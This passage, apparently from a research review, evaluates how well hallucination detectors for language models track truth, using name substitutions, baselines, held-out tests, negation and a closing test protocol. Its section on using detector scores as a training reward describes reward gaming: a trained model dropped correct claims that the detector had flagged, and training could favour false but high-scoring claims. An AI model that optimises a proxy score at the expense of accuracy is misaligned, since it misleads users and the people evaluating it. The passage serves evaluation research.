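| LLaMA-65B | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 34% | 45% |
| PaLM-540B | 24% | 41% | 48% |

All three models got worse, although nothing relevant to the inference had changed. Common names did more damage than rare ones, whereas a simple preference for familiar names would have the opposite effect. McKenna and colleagues explain that models use names to recall statements from training, which interferes when a familiar name appears in a new statement. Some of the new sentences are also odd, which could lower a model's confidence. The models are old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but the result is a good reason to test both rare and common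 replacements.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, put false names into the conversation around a question. They started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then showed the model made-up answers, attributed to other AI agents, that all gave the same plausible but wrong name. For a question about a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, the agents might name Jacob Palis instead of Marcelo Viana. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

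In another part of the study, the researchers replaced the right name with the wrong one in factual claims, and the prompt attributed these claims to sources ranging from friends to academic papers. They also asked related questions about each correct answer, such as whether Belfast is in Waldo County, Maine. Models were more likely to keep their original answers when they answered these related questions correctly. With one round of misleading peer answers, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 18% for the facts with the most consistent related answers and by 29% for those with the least consistent ones.

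This experiment measures how easily a model changes its answer under pressure. A detector might still have recognised the false name, so the 33.8% is weak evidence about detection. The more consistent facts also tended to be more popular and easier, so the study doesn't separate firm knowledge from familiarity. Its lesson for the name substitution test is that repeated correct answers to one question are a weak check of what a model knows. Adding a few related questions would make the check stronger.

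### Experiments on detectors

Substitution can also serve as a method of detection. Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, has a model generate altered versions of a statement, such as changing "Einstein developed the theory of relativity" to "Newton developed the theory of relativity". Other alterations change dates, numbers or causes. The method asks for the model's confidence in each version and calculates

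sensitivity = average of |confidence in the original − confidence in the altered version|

Feng reasons that a model that has learned a fact will react strongly when names or other key facts are changed, so low sensitivity suggests a hallucination. The method combines this sensitivity with how much the confidence varies. It had an F1 of 0.82 on 100 questions, compared with 0.79 for the best alternative. Without the changes to key facts, its F1 fell to 0.77.

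The absolute value removes the direction of the change, which the name substitution test needs. Suppose a model gives "Newton developed the theory of relativity" a confidence of 0.1 and the Einstein version 0.9. The sensitivity is 0.8 whichever one is the original, so the false statement looks as well supported as the true one. Conversely, an obscure true claim looks like a hallucination if the model gives Ronald Wayne and Gary Kildall a confidence of 0.5 each, because the sensitivity is then zero. Feng's datasets are small and don't match names for familiarity, so the F1 doesn't show how often either problem occurs. The paper's examples are also hard to follow. A claim about the length of the Nile has a sensitivity of 0.72, one of the highest in the table, but the paper attributes the warning to minimal sensitivity.

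Wu and Wei give the strongest evidence that a trained probe can respond when only the answer changes. They built more than a million short statements from Wikidata, with a true and a false version for each subject. The false version uses an answer that is true of someone else, so "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" becomes "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The subjects ranged from obscure to famous, and the relations in the test set didn't appear in training.

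A probe that reads every layer, trained on a million labels, had an AUC of 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.94 on the largest (72 billion). The subject's fame can't explain these scores, because each subject appears in both a true and a false statement. The AUC also rose steadily with model size, as we'd expect if the probe draws on stored facts.

Plausibility could still account for part of the result. One pair gives the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* as Hindi or Korean, and someone who had never heard of the film could guess from its title. Larger models would probably be better at such guesses. Two of the test relations reveal the answer more directly. For given names, a classifier that processed one statement at a time reached an AUC of 0.85 from spelling alone, because the given name of Genichi Kawakami is obviously more likely to be "Gen'ichi"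 than "Angelo". The false answers would need to be as familiar and fitting as the true ones before the AUC could measure sensitivity to truth.

Wu and Wei also trained their probes on pairs of this kind and scored whole statements. An entity-level detector trained on web-checked answers may have learned something else. None of these experiments applies the two-by-two test to such a detector, so the test remains a proposal for that case.

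A first attempt could use the 904 errors that Obeso and colleagues inserted to check their annotator. Each has an unaltered original, so running the probes on both versions would give 904 paired differences. The full test would need new pairs because those errors weren't matched for familiarity. With 400 famous and 400 obscure pairs, the model would have to read 1,600 short sentences only once each.

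## Held-out and adversarial evaluations

Researchers have not yet run the name substitution test on detectors trained with web-checked labels, so evidence about these detectors has to come from other checks. Researchers have compared detectors with crude baselines, moved them to new tasks and datasets, negated the claims, and used a detector's scores to train a model. These checks are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to pass by using a shortcut. Most of these studies score whole answers instead of single entities, and several test whether a source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true, but the same kinds of shortcut can inflate the scores in these cases too.

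### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a simple rule or classifier that uses only surface features of a dataset, such as answer length. If it scores about as well as a detector, the detector's score is poor evidence that the detector tracks truth.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tried a simple baseline on RAGTruth. The answers in this corpus come from three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarizing, and writing prose from structured records ("data-to-text"). The baseline flagged every data-to-text answer and no others.

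On answers from Llama-2-7B, the rule had an AUC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares a model's use of the supplied text with its use of stored knowledge, had 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version. SAPLMA, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, had 0.70.

The rule works because the tasks have very different error rates. In the test set, about 82% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers contain a hallucination, compared with about 34% of its other answers. Data-to-text therefore makes up 54% of the hallucinated answers and only 12% of the rest. The earlier formula for a two-valued score gives the same result as the experiment:

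AUC = ½ + ½(0.54 − 0.12) = 0.71

A matching score doesn't prove that ReDeEP relies on the task, since two detectors can reach the same AUC by ranking different pairs correctly. Scoring each task separately is more informative, because the task can't be used to tell answers apart when they all come from the same task. The table gives ReDeEP's AUCs.

| Model that wrote the answers | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All together |
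|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For all three models, the overall AUC is higher than the AUC on any single task. With Llama-2-7B, only about 27% of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUC compare two answers from the same task. ReDeEP ranks about 55% of those pairs correctly, so it must rank about 80% of the pairs from different tasks correctly to reach an overall AUC of 0.73.

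Probes could use the same shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama's activations to recognise data-to-text prompts, and it did so perfectly.

Within each of the three tasks, linear probes trained to detect hallucinations still did better than chance, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69. These figures match the recall or precision column to four decimal places, which suggests the researchers calculated them from yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores. That usually lowers an AUC, so the probes may have ranked answers somewhat better than these figures indicate.

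Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a text baseline in a larger study of twenty-two detection methods, twelve models and six corpora. In four of the corpora, the model reads supplied answers instead of writing its own, and the prompt contains both the correct answer and a false one. The baseline measures how similar the wording of the two answers is. Without access to a model's activations, it had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a corpus of false answers written by ChatGPT.

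However, the control needs the correct answer for comparison, which a detector in ordinary use wouldn't have. The 0.98 shows that the test is very easy when the prompt reveals the answer, but not that a reader could spot the false answers from their wording alone.

A baseline can also reveal only the shortcuts it was designed to test. For example, a baseline that uses only task type can't show whether a detector relies on familiarity. For an entity-level detector, useful baselines would include the length of the name, its position in the sentence, how common it is, and how well known the subject is. Popularity is especially important because Wikipedia page views did nearly as well as probes on the unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues collected.

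### A probe that passes the task check

A more recent detector does much better within tasks. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate "observer" model read the source passages, the question and the finished answer. They took the observer's activations from a middle layer, averaged them over the answer, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The observer only reads text, so the method can check answers from a model whose activations are private.

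The training set was 15,090 RAGTruth answers with human labels. On 2,700 test answers, AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.89 across four observers. Within single tasks, it was 0.86 to 0.88 for data-to-text, 0.86 to 0.87 for question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 for summarization. Task type therefore explains little of this probe's score.

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested answer length as a baseline. Length alone had an AUC of 0.66, but the best probe's AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.88 when they compared answers of similar length.

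The six models that wrote the answers also have very different error rates, from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, so a probe could score higher by recognising a model's writing style. The best probe's AUC, computed separately for each model and then averaged, was 0.86. For GPT-4 alone it was 0.81. A stricter test would hold both the task and the writing model fixed.

The observer probes also did far better than asking the observer directly whether the passages supported the answer, which gave AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73 across the same four models. This comparison used only one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap.

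These results show a strong signal of whether a source supports an answer, but the observer can read the source. They are weaker evidence about a detector that reads a biography without a source and has to rely on what its model learned in training.

### Holding out names, tasks and models

Researchers usually test a detector on text that it didn't train on. But if they split the text at random, the same names, subjects or prompts can appear in both the training and test sets. The detector may then have learned that "Steve Jobs" usually has a "true" label, which doesn't help it judge other names.

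Keeping every test name out of training prevents this kind of memorisation, but a detector can still score well by rating famous names as more likely to be true, because holding out a name does not change how well known it is. The simple familiarity detector described earlier would keep its AUC of 0.85 on entirely new names if the false ones were again mostly unfamiliar and the true ones mostly familiar.

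Holding out a whole task is a harder test. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. Most AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.60. SAPLMA had the best result, reaching 0.65 on data-to-text after training on summaries.

Some of these figures are weak evidence about how well a detector ranks answers. One type of probe had a recall of 100% in all six cross-task tests and an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51, so it had flagged nearly everything. An AUC based on yes-or-no predictions is 0.5 whenever a detector flags everything, even if its underlying scores put most errors above most correct answers. The probe's threshold failed to transfer, but its ranking might have transferred.

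Rathmayr and colleagues held out models instead of tasks. They retrained their probe without the answers from one of the six models, then tested it on that model's answers. But all six models answered the same prompts, so the test prompts still appeared in the training data. Leaving out GPT-4's answers, for instance, still leaves five other answers to each prompt. In a stricter version, the researchers kept all the test prompts out of training as well.

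Excluding a model in this way changed the average AUC by only −0.003, with changes for individual models ranging from −0.018 to +0.013. So the probe had not just learned the habits of particular models. But all six models date from 2023 and may make similar mistakes, and the same labelling rules apply to every answer. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that their RAGTruth results can't show by themselves whether the probe tracks support from the source or one set of labelling habits.

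### New datasets

Testing on another team's dataset changes the labelling rules, topics and error types at once, so the test is demanding but failures are hard to interpret.

Dubanowska and colleagues took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.52, SAPLMA 0.55 and the linear probe 0.51. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but developers still have to choose its settings for each dataset. On a third dataset, Dolly, it had an AUC of 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

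These results are strong evidence that the detectors don't recognise hallucinations in general, but weaker evidence that they learned nothing about correctness. A detector can learn to recognise one type of real error and then be tested on a dataset that contains another, as with the summaries studied by Goyal and Durrett. If a second probe trained on the new dataset does well there and the original does badly, the activations contain a usable signal that the original probe didn't learn.

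Hussain and Kantarcioglu kept the same corpus but changed how the answers were produced. Their probe, DRIFT, measures how a model's activations change between four of its upper layers. Its AUC fell from 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers to 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

They attribute the drop to the fact that a probe can no longer exploit a correct answer supplied in the prompt. This probably explains much of the drop, but the original false answers were deliberately generated with ChatGPT, while the new ones are natural errors, so the drop may also reflect errors that are harder to detect.

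On RAGTruth, where the models also wrote their own answers, the AUC range mentioned earlier, 0.43 to 0.57, comes from the text of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper. But their main results table lists 0.78 for a probe that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers and 0.39 for another method, PRISM, both outside that range. Until they explain the 0.78, their claim that every method failed on RAGTruth is unreliable.

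The results for observer probes also suggest that activation-based detectors can work on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers in total, and DRIFT gives its classifier 49,164 numbers for each one. A classifier with so many inputs and so few examples can easily memorise its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues had about thirty times as many answers, and they still had to limit the classifier's flexibility to get their best results.

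### The result on HaluBench

In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, the strongest evidence for probes comes from HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains. DRIFT and SAPLMA each had an AUC of about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. Most methods trained without correctness labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68.

How much this result shows depends on where HaluBench's wrong answers came from. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe them as freely generated. If they are natural errors, the result is good evidence that supervised probes can detect mistakes models actually make. If some are altered versions of correct answers, the probes may partly be detecting traces of the alteration, as they can with entity swaps.

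The text control should help to settle this, but its published scores conflict. It scores about 0.50 in a diagram covering corpora where models write their own answers, but 0.77 on HaluBench in the main table. A score of 0.77 would mean that wording explains much, though not all, of the probes' lead over guessing, while 0.50 would mean that it explains none of it.

Other details suggest that the right and wrong answers differ in some simple way. The best method did about as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set. Model size also made little difference. DRIFT reached 0.90 on the smallest model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, and almost the same on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A probe that relied on stored facts should usually improve with model size, though size would matter less if the questions came with passages containing the answers.

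By contrast, results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, are modest evidence of a real signal. DRIFT's AUC ranged from 0.59 on a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.81 on a 72-billion-parameter one, as we'd expect if factual knowledge helps. SAPLMA reached 0.75 with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.69 for the text control.

Testing on common misconceptions also helps expose detectors that rely on plausibility. The probe based on variation across ten answers had an AUC of 0.82 on HaluBench but only 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that models repeat popular myths with confidence, so their activations vary less for the myths than for the correct answers.

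### What counts as a new test

Two datasets with different names can share the same shortcut. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, not the detector alone. They sort benchmarks by whether the errors are natural, synthetic, or "semi-natural". Models produce semi-natural errors under conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as when someone withholds a passage that contains the answer.

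Performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. A detector trained on one dataset of swapped names and tested on another may score well by picking up traces of the swapping that both datasets share.

Labelling differences can also make a detector look worse than it is. Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts in which several people had marked the false spans, and scored each person's marks as if they were a detector's predictions. They first used the words that most of the other people had marked as the correct answer, and the average F1 was 0.65 for overlapping characters but 0.29 for exact spans. When they instead used every word that anyone else had marked, the exact-span score fell to 0.07. A careful human would therefore seem to fail under some scoring rules, and a detector's low span-level score on a new dataset may reflect different boundaries as much as missed errors.

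Transfer can also vary between tasks within one outside dataset. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their observer probes on HaluEval without further training. AUC was 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The success on questions makes it less likely that the probes learned only RAGTruth's labelling patterns. But HaluEval's errors are synthetic, and unfamiliarity with the task is unlikely to explain the much lower AUC on summaries, since the training data included summaries.

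Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, trained two larger detectors, both Qwen3 models, on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples from their own benchmark, HaluCheck. Both improved on new HaluCheck examples and on an outside set of Chinese texts, but did worse on outside English texts and on records of AI agents at work. The researchers suggest that the synthetic training data differs from the outside benchmarks in its types of error and the complexity of its contexts.

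HaluCheck also shows why a test set needs true items that look unfamiliar. One part contains only descriptions of invented entities, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar name would get a perfect score. Without special training, Qwen3-8B had a recall of 96% on the English version of this part, but its accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing, on English texts about real entities, some with altered facts.

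Qiu and colleagues report that models that do well on HaluCheck also tend to do well at detecting natural errors. This supports using the benchmark to compare general-purpose models, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on the benchmark will work on natural errors, because the detector can learn patterns specific to the synthetic examples.

### Negated sentences

A tester can also change the form of a sentence but keep its subject matter, for example by adding "not" to a simple claim. This reverses the claim's truth but leaves its names in place. "Barack Obama was not born in Chicago" is true, although it names the same person and city as the false claim that he was born there.

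A detector that used only the names in a sentence would give the sentence and its negation the same score. If it had an AUC of 0.85 on ordinary sentences, its AUC on their negations would be 0.15, because negation makes every true claim false and every false claim true.

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran an early version of this test on SAPLMA-type probes. They trained the probes on LLaMA-30B activations, using short true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The probes generally did well on ordinary statements about a new subject, but five of six probes did worse than guessing on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

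Adding examples didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained new probes on the ordinary version of every test statement and on hundreds of negated statements about another subject, but accuracy on the new negated statements was still poor.

They concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation. They list other properties that could similarly mislead a tester, including being commonly believed and being easy to verify online. The second is close to what web-checked labels measure.

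The experiment used an early model, so it is weak evidence of how well current probes handle negation. But it shows that success on a new subject doesn't prove that a probe tracks truth. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing detectors on negation and other logical rules. For example, a detector should give "neither A nor B is true" the same verdict as "A is false and B is false".

A probe could fail on negated claims even if it tracks truth in ordinary sentences, because most factual text contains few negations and the probe may never have learned to handle them. Success is also ambiguous, because a detector could learn to score how plausible a claim is and then reverse the score whenever the sentence contains "not". Such a detector would accept a popular myth and flag its correct denial, so the test is more informative if it includes myths and surprising truths.

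Negation is also hard to label at the entity level. In "Barack Obama was not born in Honolulu", the city is correct and the error is in the word "not". A tester would have to score the whole claim, or decide beforehand which span the detector should flag.

### Using a detector as a training reward

A benchmark tests a detector on a fixed set of answers. If a developer instead uses the detector's score as a reward, the model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can then become a worse guide to truth, because training favours whatever raises it, including false claims that the detector scores highly.

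Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes in this way to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. They began with LongFact++, the prompts that Obeso and colleagues wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about five million entities in the model's answers and checked them with a web search. Those labels trained the probes that detect errors, and further labels from Gemini trained the probes that supply the reward. Training then worked as follows:

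1. Gemma answers a prompt, and a probe locates the entities in the answer.
2. A second probe flags the entities that are likely to be false.
3. Gemma sees each flagged entity in a separate prompt and decides whether to keep, correct or retract the claim.
4. Other probes estimate whether the correction or retraction is a good one, and this estimate becomes the main part of the reward.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change what Gemma wrote but not how the copy represented that text.

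On new prompts, the full system had 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 of those percentage points to the trained model making fewer errors in its first draft. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came directly from correcting and retracting claims.

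Training produced only part of this improvement. The original model already had about 31% fewer hallucinations when it used the same error-detecting probes and inserted its own corrections.

### Checking for real gains

The researchers had Gemini search the web and grade the final answers again, because a higher reward would not show that the model had become more accurate. They also checked whether the model was avoiding errors by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, and scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

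These checks make it unlikely that the model had simply become vague. They are weaker evidence that its claims became more accurate, because the final grading used the same prompts and search tools as the training labels. If Gemini tends to reject obscure claims that it can't confirm, the probes could learn this bias, the reward could strengthen it, and the result would be graded as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say that they audited labels by hand. A different grader with access to specialist sources would give a more independent result.

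Counting claims doesn't rule out this problem either, because a model could replace every obscure fact with a better-known one and still make 63 claims per answer.

Before training, when Gemma inserted corrections as it wrote, it kept about 29% to 44% of the true claims that the detector flagged by mistake. After training, it kept almost none. The reward encouraged this because keeping a flagged claim earned nothing. Each answer had about one such false alarm, so the trained model usually changed or withdrew a correct statement somewhere. The 58% figure already counts each of these losses as a new error, but only for claims that Gemini correctly labelled as true.

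The losses would be much larger with a detector that tracked only plausibility. In the Apple example, a model that withdrew every claim such a detector flagged would remove the true claim about Wayne and leave the false one about Gates. Over many rounds of training, it would probably write more about famous people and well-known facts, while its confident errors remained. The detector's scores would improve even if the text became less accurate.

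In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma according to its own written ratings of its corrections instead of the probes' scores. The model hallucinated more after training, which they attribute to the ratings poorly distinguishing good corrections from bad ones.

The probes' success is therefore evidence that they carry some useful information about correctness. It doesn't show how much, since the training was fairly short and the grader wasn't independent. A stronger check would grade claims about famous and obscure subjects separately and record how many true claims about obscure subjects remain after training.

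### A short test protocol

The steps below go roughly from least to most effort. Before starting, the tester should decide whether "correct" means true of the world or supported by a source, and have people check a sample of the labels. The cut-offs are suggestions.

| Step | Result that would count against truth-tracking |
|---|---|
| Score simple baselines on the same spans, using name length, position, task, and the fame of the name and subject | A baseline comes within about 0.05 AUC of the detector |
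| Compare true and false spans only within the same task and at similar levels of familiarity | The detector's AUC falls close to 0.5 |
| Keep the test names, subjects and prompts out of training | The AUC falls sharply, although the types of error are the same |
| Test on natural errors from another source, including popular misconceptions | The AUC is near or below 0.5, although a probe trained on the new data does well |
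| Negate claims that the model demonstrably understands in both forms | True negations get higher hallucination scores than false ones |
| Run the two-by-two name substitution test on facts that the model knows | Scores follow the fame of the name and hardly change with the truth of the claim |
| Train a copy of the model on the detector's score, then grade its claims with independent sources | The detector's scores improve but accuracy doesn't, or true claims about obscure subjects disappear |
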